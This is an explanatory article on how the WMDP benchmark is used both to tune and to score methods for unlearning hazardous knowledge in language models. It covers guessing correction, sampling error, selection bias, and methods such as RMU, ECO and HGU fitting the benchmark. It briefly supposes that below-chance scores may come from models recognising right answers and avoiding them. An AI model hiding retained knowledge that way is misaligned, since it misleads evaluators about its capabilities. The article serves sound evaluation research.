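# Hazard-knowledge unlearning and the public benchmark that both tunes and scores it

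## What a near-chance score means, and how far tuning alone can lower it

Language models learn from huge collections of text, and some of that text could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge such as this. Developers commonly test it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. If a model does well on the questions before unlearning and little better than blind guessing afterwards, they take the fall as a sign that the knowledge is gone. But anyone can read the questions, so developers can also use them to build and adjust the methods that the questions are supposed to test.

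*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the questions and an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads. RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Blind guessing would score 25%, since each question has four choices. Whether the drop shows that the knowledge was removed depends on how much a model scoring 31.2% could still know, and on how much of the drop a developer could get by trying many settings and keeping the one that scored lowest.

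### From accuracy to answers known

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among the four options. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (a − 0.25)/0.75. Zephyr's 63.7% gives a k of about 52%, and its 31.2% gives about 8%, or roughly 105 of the 1,273 biology questions. The first release of the paper, which used an earlier version of both the questions and the method, reported 65.5% and 29.3%, which give about 54% and 6%.

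Li and colleagues also ran RMU on two larger open models and on the cybersecurity questions. The k columns below show the models' accuracies after the correction.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RMU | k before | k after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 52% | 8% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 25% | 4% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 75.3% | 30.7% | 67% | 8% |
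| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 49.7% | 29.0% | 33% | 5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 74.8% | 34.0% | 66% | 12% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 52.0% | 30.8% | 36% | 8% |

After correcting for guessing, Zephyr knew only about a quarter of the cybersecurity answers before unlearning, so the fall in its score from 44% to 28% represents less forgetting than it may seem.

Educational testers have corrected for guessing for decades. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests of language models, cites work on partial knowledge going back to Bruno de Finetti's 1965 paper. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the same correction to each question. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer on a four-option question loses a third of a point, so a blind guesser averages zero.

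The formula holds only if a model either fully knows the answer or has no idea, guesses evenly when it has no idea, and always picks one of the four letters. Unlearned models can violate each of these assumptions.

A near-chance score can reflect partial knowledge. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia, and must choose among Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Auckland, may still remember that Auckland is in New Zealand. They then guess among three cities and are right a third of the time. Zephyr's 31.2% is consistent with a model that knows 8% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. It is equally consistent with a model that knows no answers but can rule out one wrong option on about three questions in four, or two wrong options on one question in four. These possibilities are quite different for someone worried about misuse, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

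*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes asking each question several times with altered answer choices and giving credit only for consistent success. A random guesser gets ten out of ten about once in ten million attempts with five options, and about once in a million with four. A model that can always rule out one of the four does so about once in 59,000 attempts. Requiring ten correct answers would therefore keep the credit for answers a model knows outright and remove most of the credit for half-knowledge. The standard WMDP procedure asks each question once.

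Auditors of the WMDP questions have also looked for clues in the wording of the options. Such clues have the opposite effect, because they raise accuracy without any knowledge. Suppose a model could reach 35% by always choosing the most detailed-looking option. The right floor would then be 35%, Zephyr's starting k would drop from 52% to 44%, and its final score would be lower than a model could get without knowing anything.

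Scores under 25% make k negative, but different causes can produce the same k. Suppose a model must write out its answers. If it produces gibberish or a refusal on 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it scores 15%, for a k of −13%. A model that recognises the right option on 40% of the questions, avoids it every time, and guesses on the rest also scores 15%, though it has kept the knowledge. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026), a study of chart reading, treats skipped questions more fairly. It computes its guessing penalty from the rate of wrong choices, so a skipped question need not drag the score below zero.

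Li and colleagues used top-logit scoring, which takes as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. Every question therefore gets an answer, but the model can still avoid the correct one, so the below-chance scores measured in some later tests suggest that the knowledge was not fully removed.

### Sampling error

The 1,273 biology questions are a sample of what someone might ask on the subject. An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.3 percentage points for 1,273 questions at 30%. Zephyr's 31.2% therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 28.7% to 33.7%, or a k between 5% and 12%. Pure guessing would average 25%, which is well outside that interval and about five standard errors below Zephyr's score, so the score is near chance but not at chance.

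The formula treats the questions as independent, but they probably aren't quite. Li and colleagues' question writers worked from research papers, and a model will tend to get questions from the same paper right or wrong together. If, for illustration, questions came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard error would grow by about a third. Published margins of error on WMDP are therefore, if anything, too narrow.

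Sampling error is much larger on small test sets. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from publication as too sensitive and tested Zephyr on them before and after unlearning. At 25% accuracy, the standard error for 122 questions is about 3.9 points, so a model that only guesses could score anywhere from 17% to 33%. A set that size can confirm that accuracy fell by 30 points, but it is far too small to distinguish a final score of 25% from one of 31%, which is about what a model would score if it could answer a twelfth of the questions and guessed on the rest.

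### The best of a hundred configurations

Suppose a developer trains 100 configurations of an unlearning method, varying the layer of the model it works on, the number of training steps and the loss weights, which set the balance between forgetting and preserving other abilities. Suppose also that every configuration would score 30% on an endless supply of similar questions. On the 1,273 available questions, their scores will vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 scores will be, on average, 2.5 standard deviations below 30%, so a developer who reports the lowest score will report about 26.8%.

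Luck alone thus lowers accuracy by about 3 points. After correction for guessing, this small drop takes k from 6.7% to 2.4%, so nearly two thirds of the remaining knowledge seems to have gone. Near chance, small selection effects make a large difference to the claim a developer cares about most.

The effect grows very slowly with further searching. The best of a thousand configurations looks about 3.2 standard errors better than it is, and the best of a million about 4.9, or a little over 6 points. Zephyr's accuracy fell by 32.5 points, and by 36.2 in the first release. Even the smaller drop is about 24 standard errors, far more than any feasible search could produce by luck. Real searches also try far fewer than a million configurations. For LLMU, one of the rival methods in their comparison, Li and colleagues searched 36 settings, combining four learning rates, three step counts and three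 weights on the forgetting loss. If all 36 were equally good, the best would look about 2.1 standard errors better than it is.

The selection effect is largest when the configurations' errors are independent. All the configurations of one method start from the same model and train on the same text, so a question that happens to be easy for one is likely to be easy for the others. The part of the error they share moves every score together, so picking the lowest score gains nothing from it. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the selection effect shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), from 3.2 points to 2.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.0 at 0.9. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) showed the same thing for image classifiers, both in theory and by experiment. It is less clear whether this holds as strongly for models that RMU has scrambled. When a model has been reduced to guessing,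 tiny differences between configurations may determine which letters it picks, and the errors could then be less correlated.

Selection noise can distort rankings. If two methods score 29% and 30.5% and their answers are unrelated, the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is larger than the gap. Comparing the methods question by question is more precise. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error drops to 0.9 points, but the gap is still under two standard errors. Unequal tuning adds to the problem. If a developer tries 100 configurations of a new method and 5 of an old one, the new method gains an advantage of about 1.7 points even when the two are equally good, again assuming independent errors.

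*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this bias the winner's curse and proposes choosing a configuration on one part of the benchmark, scoring it on the rest, and averaging over many such splits. WMDP users could do this today, but their scores would be somewhat less precise, since half of the biology questions give a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the full set.

### What happened to other reused test sets

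So far we have assumed that the developer picks from a fixed list. In practice, developers look at a score, change something, and look again, so each choice depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began its formal study, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) gave tuning a model's settings as a prominent example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

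Dwork and colleagues generated data points with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every point by a coin flip, so that no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst split the data into a training half and a holdout half of 10,000 points each, kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves, and classified points by a vote of the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the reused holdout. The standard deviation was less than half a point, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the score. It came from combining hundreds of small coincidental correlations. Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls what the analyst learns from the holdout. If the training and holdout results roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the analyst gets the holdout figure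 with noise added.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the corresponding rates for competition leaderboards. With k submissions and n test questions, picking the best of a fixed list produces an error of order √(log k / n). An attacker can reach an error of order √(k/n) by submitting random answer sheets, keeping those that beat the average, and taking their majority vote on each question. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the fixed-list error by about 40% and the attacker's tenfold. The paper's proposed mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

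A developer who adjusts layers and loss weights is much closer to the honest case than to the attacker, because those settings don't let the developer control the answers to individual questions. The four-choice format also limits overfitting somewhat. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) showed that the worst-case bias shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then determined how much overfitting is possible for a given number of answers, submissions and questions. Four options protect better than two, but much less than the thousand categories of ImageNet, the image collection on which researchers have mostly studied the problem.

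Real competitions have shown less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little in 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest. When they compared the top ten entries with one another and corrected for the number of comparisons, only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the winner, even though the test set was several times the size of WMDP's biology part.

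In the best-known replication, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of ten years of test-set reuse. They built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They split the drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test set over years of reuse, differences between the old and new images, and ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error could explain only about a point.

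To separate the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared many models. The latest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting the old test set. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test with about 1.7. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. Three versions of their ImageNet test, all correctly labelled and drawn from the same pool, gave average accuracies up to 14 points apart, depending on how readily human annotators had recognised the chosen images. The study could not rule out that reusing the old test set caused about the same drop in every model, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

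Scores on fresh questions written to check an unlearned model are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the unlearned model scores 31% on WMDP and 45% on a new set. The method may have been fitted to WMDP, or the new questions may just be easier. Interpreting the gap requires testing the original model on both sets. If it also scores 14 points higher on the new set, the difference in difficulty explains the whole gap.

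### When the aim is a low score

Because scores are noisy, tuning and scoring on the same benchmark makes an unlearned model look more ignorant than it is, just as it makes an image classifier look more accurate than it is. The reassuring evidence from ImageNet applies much less well to unlearning.

One of Recht and colleagues' explanations for the missing overfitting was that researchers compare only a narrow class of models, because they discard any setting that fails to reach high accuracy on the training data. A low score is easier to get by accident than a high one, and can arise in many ways. For example, a model that answers "A" to everything will score about 25% on a balanced test. Developers guard against crude damage by checking that general ability survives, and Zephyr's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But damage confined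 to questions that look like the forbidden topic would pass both that check and the WMDP check.

As image classifiers approach 100% accuracy, the sampling error of their scores shrinks, so the test gets harder to overfit. On 1,273 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points at 95% accuracy but 1.2 points at 25%, and it stays at 1.2 however good unlearning methods get. Competing methods also crowd into the few points above chance, where noise can reorder them. This crowding weakens the ImageNet team's best diagnostic, which needed models spread over a wide range of scores.

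*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives a tuning procedure direct access to the test questions. It traces the habit of tuning on the reported data to some of the best-known language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, and points out that the room for overfitting depends on how much the settings influence accuracy. In unlearning that influence is very large, because a single weight can decide whether a model keeps or loses its biology knowledge. A developer who tunes against WMDP is therefore searching among models that differ in how they answer WMDP questions. The drop in score this search finds would show up again on more questions of the same kind, but that doesn't establish what change in the model produced it.

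The effect of systematic fitting of this sort is not limited to 3 or 6 points. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows how far it can raise a score, using small versions of T5, an older Google model, fitted to public test sets. The best of them scored 95.2% on MMLU, against 80.9% for the strongest model on the public leaderboard used for comparison. On a translation test, the fitted model scored 89.4 and the leader 26.2. Training directly on the test is the extreme case, but milder fitting could still have a large effect, even if no unlearning researcher trains on the test. A method might learn to disrupt a model whenever it meets four lettered options under a biology heading, or whenever the text resembles the source papers of the questions. Either would lower accuracy from 64% to about 25%, but only the second would have much to do with knowledge.

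Some published figures suggest a fit by topic. RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which are general and not selected for hazard, from 52.4% to 25.9%, but cut its accuracy on college biology by only 5 points. The virology drop is much too large to be noise. RMU may have removed virology knowledge wholesale, or made the model fail on anything that reads like virology.

Tuning on one half of WMDP and scoring on the other, the remedy for the winner's curse, would not show whether a method has merely fitted the benchmark. Both halves have the same authors, four-option format and topics, so a method that has fitted any of these will do equally well on the half it never saw.

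## How published methods have used the questions that score them

Splitting WMDP into halves cannot reveal whether a method has fitted the benchmark's format or topics, so readers also need to know how developers used the questions while building the method. Suppose a model should forget beekeeping and is tested with a public quiz. Developers would use the quiz most directly by training the model to get its questions wrong. They could instead leave the model unchanged and train a filter on the quiz questions to recognise them and block the answers. They could also try many settings and keep whichever gives the lowest quiz score, or train the model to forget the articles that the quiz's author drew on. To avoid using the quiz at all during development, they would choose a beekeeping textbook independently, fix every setting in advance and give the quiz once, at the end. A score of 27% would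 be good evidence of forgetting in this last case, but almost none if the model had trained on the quiz.

### How many papers rely on these tests

*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 72 papers from 2024 in Awesome LLM Unlearning, a public reading list. In 82% of them, the evaluation uses two sets of test questions: a forget set that the model should now fail and a retain set that it should still pass. WMDP works this way, with MMLU questions as the retain set. So does TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then must forget some of them. TOFU and WMDP alone appear in 31% of the papers, and five benchmarks account for almost half. Papers that used any of those five received about 80% of the citations in the survey.

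Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the reading list reflects its curators' choices. They consulted it in September 2024, so their survey leaves out later work. The survey also covers how researchers evaluated their methods, not how they tuned them. The 82% is the share of papers whose developers could have fitted their methods to a fixed set of test questions. Finding out how many did so would take a close reading of each method.

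Li and colleagues warned in the WMDP paper that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that nonetheless tested unlearning only on WMDP, and found that most papers using the popular benchmarks left out such caveats.

### Training on the test, and filters built from it

The clearest cases of training on test questions involve PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for making models safer, rather than WMDP. PKU-SafeRLHF has its own held-out test questions, but Thaker and colleagues found two 2024 papers, *WPN* and *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, that claimed success on the same items used for training. They report no case of training a model's weights on WMDP questions. The direct use of WMDP questions they found was in filters.

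A filter intercepts questions before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, without changing the model. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for questions. A scoring function s(x) rates each question x, and the system replaces the question with an altered version if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Filtering does little harm to the model's other abilities, but the knowledge stays in the model and can come out if someone gets past the filter.

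A simple string search can get near-perfect accuracy on an unlearning benchmark. Thaker and colleagues showed this on TOFU, where every question-and-answer pair contains the name of an invented author. Their filter searches each pair for the names of authors the model should forget and returns a fixed refusal if it finds one. It blocked every forget question when the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. When the model had to forget 10%, the filter blocked 99.7%, missing one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a question it should have let through. Strictly, TOFU's goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the authors, and such a model would make up an answer instead of refusing.

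Thaker and colleagues object that the best filter for a benchmark is one that exploits the content or format of the test questions, which gives developers a reason to look at those questions. They do not conclude that filters are illegitimate. If users can reach a model only through a company's servers, a filter may protect them better than retraining does, and requiring every method to train on the forget text would exclude some of the most effective tools.

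Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on the WMDP corpora, the articles and other scraped text that Li and colleagues collected for unlearning methods to train on, and used it to sort the benchmark's multiple-choice questions into hazardous and harmless. It did no better than chance, probably because scraped articles differ so much from four-option questions. A developer who wants a filter that works on WMDP will therefore be even more strongly tempted to train it on the questions.

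### The case of ECO

Liu, Wang and colleagues published the method ECO (Embedding-Corrupted Prompts) in June 2024. A classifier first decides whether a question belongs to the material the model should forget. If it does, ECO distorts the question's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model, so that the model gives a fluent but uninformed answer. The model's weights don't change. Liu, Wang and colleagues claimed the best results to date on four benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP.

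For WMDP, the classifier was trained on the benchmark's questions instead of the unlearning corpus. Thaker and colleagues found that it had learned to look for the word "college". The standard testing software puts a line above every question, introducing multiple-choice questions on a named topic. For the harmless MMLU questions, that topic was generally a "college" subject, such as college biology, while the WMDP topics never contained the word. With the line in place, the classifier separated the two sets perfectly.

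When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, which they describe as worse than random. A classifier that loses its only cue may give every question the same label, and its accuracy then equals that label's share of the test, so the 37% may not mean that it actively confused the two subjects. It does suggest that the classifier had learned little about biology or computer security that it could use without the cue. Real users don't type that line before their questions, so ECO's score on WMDP was very weak evidence of how it would treat them.

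ECO also had trouble on TOFU when Thaker and colleagues put two questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author the model should remember. ECO's classifier assigns one label to the whole prompt, so it cannot treat the two questions differently. In one example, it classified the prompt as harmless, and the model answered both questions correctly, including the one about the forgotten author. More often, it classified the prompt as forbidden, and the answers about remembered authors got much worse.

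Thaker and colleagues say they chose ECO to show how a benchmark's structure can lead researchers to train on the test, and did not mean to single it out. They examined the first version of the ECO paper, dated 12 June 2024, so their findings apply to that version.

Thaker and colleagues then tested a filter with separate training and test questions. They trained a simple classifier on top of the Llama-2-7B model using half of the questions, with hazardous ones from WMDP and harmless ones from MMLU, and tested it on the other half. The table compares the results with the published scores of the original Zephyr-7B model and of RMU. The comparison is slightly uneven because they could not test RMU on the held-out half alone.

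| Test | Original model | RMU | Classifier, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.8% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% | 34.8% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 49.4% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 66.0% |
| MMLU overall | 58.1% | 57.1% | 54.1% |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.45 |

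Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability. As a result, RMU's chemistry score doesn't change.

On biology, the filter and RMU score half a point apart, well within sampling error, although RMU changed the model's weights and the filter did not. Readers therefore cannot tell from a WMDP biology score of about 31% whether a model has lost the knowledge or is only behind a filter. The filter also kept most of the virology score, which RMU reduced to chance.

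The filter did badly on cybersecurity. If the model guesses on every question the filter blocks, the scores correspond to blocking about 83% of the biology questions but only 22% of the cybersecurity ones, and wrongly blocking about 12% of general MMLU questions. Thaker and colleagues don't say whether they removed the topic line before training their own classifier. But a classifier that relied on that line would have caught the cybersecurity questions as easily as the biology ones, so theirs probably learned something about the subject matter. They still advise caution about the result because the classifier needed access to the benchmark's questions to work.

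### What RMU took from WMDP

RMU was exposed to the test much less than ECO was. It trains on ordinary text and never on the questions. Li and colleagues write that they "do not assume access to questions from WMDP" because they wanted methods that could remove a whole area of knowledge using only limited samples of it.

The benchmark still influenced that text. The main part of the paper describes the biology forget corpus, the text that the model should unlearn, as papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that the question writers drew on. The appendix says only that the corpus includes such papers. Either way, the corpus contains the sources of many tested facts. In the beekeeping example, a quiz writer would draw twenty questions from twenty articles and the model would unlearn those articles. A low quiz score would then show that the model had lost their content, but not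 whether it had also lost what other articles say about bees. This overlap makes WMDP a weaker test of whether forgetting a sample spreads to the whole subject, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to know.

The cybersecurity corpus is less closely tied to the questions. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for terms associated with WMDP's cybersecurity topics, had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for relevant technical detail, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The benchmark thus determined the topics, but the paper describes no overlap between these passages and the sources of the questions. RMU still brought accuracy on the cybersecurity questions close to chance.

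In the first release, the benchmark also shaped the training target. The method, then called CUT, moved the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues found the direction by taking a keyword, recording the activations for a sentence describing the reader as a novice in that subject, and subtracting those for a sentence describing an expert. The biology keywords were WMDP's own category names. RMU, the revised method, uses a random direction instead and needs no keywords.

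The settings are harder to judge. Both versions minimise a loss of the form

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget measures how far the activations on hazardous text are from the chosen target, and L_retain measures how far the activations on harmless text have drifted from the original model's. A developer has to choose the layer at which to measure the activations, the number of training steps and the weight α. If α is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the model forgets nothing.

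According to the first release, Li and colleagues tried every layer from the third to the last, five training lengths between 10 and 1,000 batches, and values of α from 1 to 10,000 in factors of ten. They settled on an α of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. Neither value is on that list, so they presumably also ran a finer search. The two values differ by a factor of about 700, so a developer has to search again for each new model, using some measure of success.

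Li and colleagues don't say which score guided the search, and they describe no separate validation questions for it. The paper splits WMDP only once, using half of the questions to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the answers from a model's internal activations, and the other half to test them. The paper plots the results of the search with WMDP accuracy on one axis and MMLU accuracy on the other. Li and colleagues probably chose the settings by the same two scores they reported.

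Some design choices probably depended on scores too. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing text for the retain loss, but used general Wikipedia text because the method worked better with it. This left no harmless virology in the retain text, so the model was not trained on which parts of virology to keep. They give this as the reason the method cannot separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to preserve.

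If Li and colleagues tried every combination on the first release's list for Zephyr, which has 32 layers, they tried 750 configurations. By the reasoning above about the best of many configurations, luck alone would have lowered RMU's score by about 4 points, or less if the configurations' errors are correlated. The searches for rival methods were smaller, with 36 settings each for LLMU and SSD and about 18 for SCRUB, which would give RMU an advantage of 1 or 2 points. In the first release, Zephyr scored 29.3% on biology with RMU and 45.2% with SCRUB, the closest rival, so luck does not explain the gap. But the rivals were not strong. SCRUB and SSD were originally methods for image classifiers that Li and colleagues had to adapt, and they note that SCRUB is known to do badly when a developer lacks most of the text to be forgotten.

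Systematic fitting is a more serious possibility than luck, and a side experiment by Li and colleagues bears on it. They also ran RMU on three ordinary MMLU subjects, taking the forget text from openly licensed textbooks rather than from the sources of the test questions. RMU still lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 60.2% to 27.3% in economics, from 56.7% to 27.8% in law and from 38.8% to 27.0% in physics. A method can evidently reach near-chance scores without training on the questions' own sources, so in this respect the overlap in the biology corpus matters less than it first seems to.

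The same experiment supports the worry that RMU fits topics. After it unlearned law, the model's accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. A test by Thaker and colleagues also supports this. They took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option, chosen at random, with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget corpus. The right answer was still there, so the change would hardly affect someone who knew it. The original Zephyr lost about 2 points on college biology and 12 on MMLU overall. The RMU model lost about 20 and 27 points, leaving it near chance. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness scored below chance in every category.

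RMU therefore belongs in the middle of the ordering by contact with the questions. Its developers didn't train on the questions or fit a filter to them, but they did train on text from the questions' sources and probably picked settings by the benchmark score. A fully independent test would use text chosen without reference to the benchmark and settings fixed in advance, for instance by tuning on economics and then applying the same procedure to biology. The large difference in α between models suggests this would be difficult, since even a change of model required a new search.

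### What counts as success in recent papers

The original WMDP results table marked its accuracy columns with a downward arrow, meaning lower is better, and listed random guessing at 25%. Later researchers have kept the arrow, but some have pushed accuracy below 25%. Doshi and Stickland, for example, tuned their methods until benchmark accuracy fell below 20%, then tested unlearned models with reworded questions.

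*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, HGU, that starts by looking for prompts on which the model tends to make things up, rather than with a list of facts to remove. It compares the model's answers with trusted documents and marks the phrases that the documents don't support. It then finds the small share of neurons that contributed most to those phrases and trains a gate on each one to turn it down, while keeping the model's other output close to the original.

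HGU's abstract reports "the strongest forgetting" on the "WMDP auxiliary task", with 14.2 on economics as its example. This task consists of the economics, law and physics subsets of MMLU and, despite its name, contains no hazardous questions. HGU scores 14.2%, 15.3% and 14.6% on the three subsets, and the table's caption states that lower is better for forgetting.

A model that had never studied economics would score about 25% by guessing. On 600 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 1.8 points, so 14.2% is about six standard errors below chance. As with the earlier below-chance scores, the model may be recognising right answers and avoiding them, or failing to write a usable answer. The wrong options may also attract people with a little knowledge, which could pull a half-informed model below chance. None of these explanations would make 14.2% better evidence of forgetting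 than 25%.

The same problem affects the comparison with other methods. On economics, RMU scored 27.3%, and FALCON, another method that edits activations, scored 24.8%. The other five rivals scored between 16.8% and 22.5%, and HGU scored 14.2%. Every unlearning method except RMU scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the ranking mostly measures how far each method pushes a model below chance.

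HGU also appears to improve knowledge it was only meant to preserve. After economics unlearning, accuracy on econometrics was 52.7%, against 45.6% for the original model. MMLU has only 114 econometrics questions, so the difference is about eight answers, and a single score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Chance, or the choice of a favourable configuration, seems a likelier explanation than a real improvement from switching off neurons.

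Zhang and colleagues vary HGU's two main settings, the share of neurons it gates and the weight on staying close to the original model. They measure the effect on the TOFU score, drift from the original model, and forgetting on WMDP. They then recommend a configuration that balances all three, so their recommendation depends partly on benchmark results. This analysis alone doesn't show how they chose the settings for their main results, and they also list "leakage-free protocols" among the paper's contributions.

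Yang and colleagues report their gains in another form. Their method, EUA, combines removal with a filter. For each question, it computes a quantity called free energy from the scores z_v that the model gives to every possible next word v:

E = −T · log Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

where T is a constant called the temperature. They interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer ready, and high energy as a sign that it doesn't. Training pushes the energy up on material to forget and keeps it separate from the energy on other material. When the finished model meets a question on the wrong side of the boundary, it refuses.

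They claim average gains over earlier methods of 24.57% with Llama models and 33.27% with Qwen models across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, which tests the removal of news articles and books. An average over three benchmarks that are scored differently can't show how far WMDP accuracy fell or whether it stopped at chance. The questions a developer uses to set the boundary between answering and refusing also matter, because a filter can pick up an accidental cue from them, as ECO's did.

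Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several question formats, such as short answers alongside multiple choice, and hold back some questions in formats developers have never seen. Held-out questions in the usual format would not have caught ECO, because the testing software would have put the same telltale line above them.

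## What audits of the questions found

Ranking methods by how close they push a model to 25%, or how far below it, makes sense only if a model without the hazardous knowledge would have to guess on every question. Suppose a model should forget beekeeping, and one question in the quiz asks how many legs an insect has. A model that had forgotten beekeeping and nothing else would still get that question right. If a share f of the questions need no forbidden knowledge, and the model answers those with accuracy b, its expected score is

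floor = 0.25 + f · (b − 0.25)

The floor is 25% only if f is zero or the model does no better than guessing on those questions. Researchers who examined WMDP's questions found both conditions unlikely.

### Harmless questions in the cybersecurity set

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, estimated this floor for the cybersecurity questions to learn what score would count as success for their method, LIRA. LIRA trains a model to represent a harmful request internally as if it were a harmless one. Human raters read a sample of 128 questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One of the 20 asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files.

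Before unlearning, their model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions. They assumed that an ideally unlearned Gemma would still score 58% on the 20 harmless questions and would guess on the other 108:

(0.25 · 108 + 0.58 · 20) / 128 = 38.6 / 128 ≈ 30%

They consider 58% a cautious assumption because the harmless questions tend to be more basic than the rest. If Gemma knew the answers to all 20, the floor would be 47/128, or about 37%. LIRA lowered Gemma's score to 37%, which they describe as optimal forgetting.

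This reading favours their own method. RMU took the same model to about 34%, which looks better if the target is 25%, but if the floor is 37%, RMU must also have destroyed some harmless knowledge. The overall score does not show which knowledge a model kept, because a model that kept the 20 harmless answers would score 37%, and so would one that lost them and kept 20 dangerous ones. Scoring the harmless and dangerous questions separately would distinguish the two, though a sample of 128 is small for that.

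With 20 harmless questions in a sample of 128, the harmless share of the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. That would put the floor between 28% and 33% on the cautious assumption, and between 33% and 42% if the model knows every harmless answer. In describing the sample, Easley and Farquhar do not say how many raters they used, and other raters might classify some questions differently. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote questions about precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, chose components that are mainly offensive, and had at least two experts from different organisations check each question. Someone who thinks an attacker needs to know about file permissions could defend keeping that question, and would put the floor closer to 25%.

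The same calculation for Zephyr, which scored 44% before unlearning, gives a cautious floor of 28.0%, and RMU lowered the score to 28.2%. If Zephyr could answer three quarters of the harmless questions, the floor would be 32.8%, more than four standard errors above RMU's score. So RMU's cybersecurity score is either at the lowest estimate of the floor or below the floor, and a score below the floor means the model has lost something it should have kept.

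### Questions that the forget text does not answer

A model that has lost exactly what the forget text teaches may also score well above 25%, because much of WMDP tests things the text doesn't cover. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *SHRED* with a method that lowers the probability of the most informative words in the text to be forgotten. The method lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points, so they checked how much the questions overlap with the benchmark's forget corpus.

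One audit searched the corpus for every word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding common words. At least one word turned up for 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers and 92.9% of the biology answers. The audit then checked the first five cybersecurity matches and found that four were coincidences. For example, "special", from an answer about Windows passwords, matched "specially" in a passage about graphics memory on phones. In another, "address" meant a location in memory in the answer and a network card's identifier in the corpus. In the one real match, the corpus contained the same command pattern as the answer, but for a different service.

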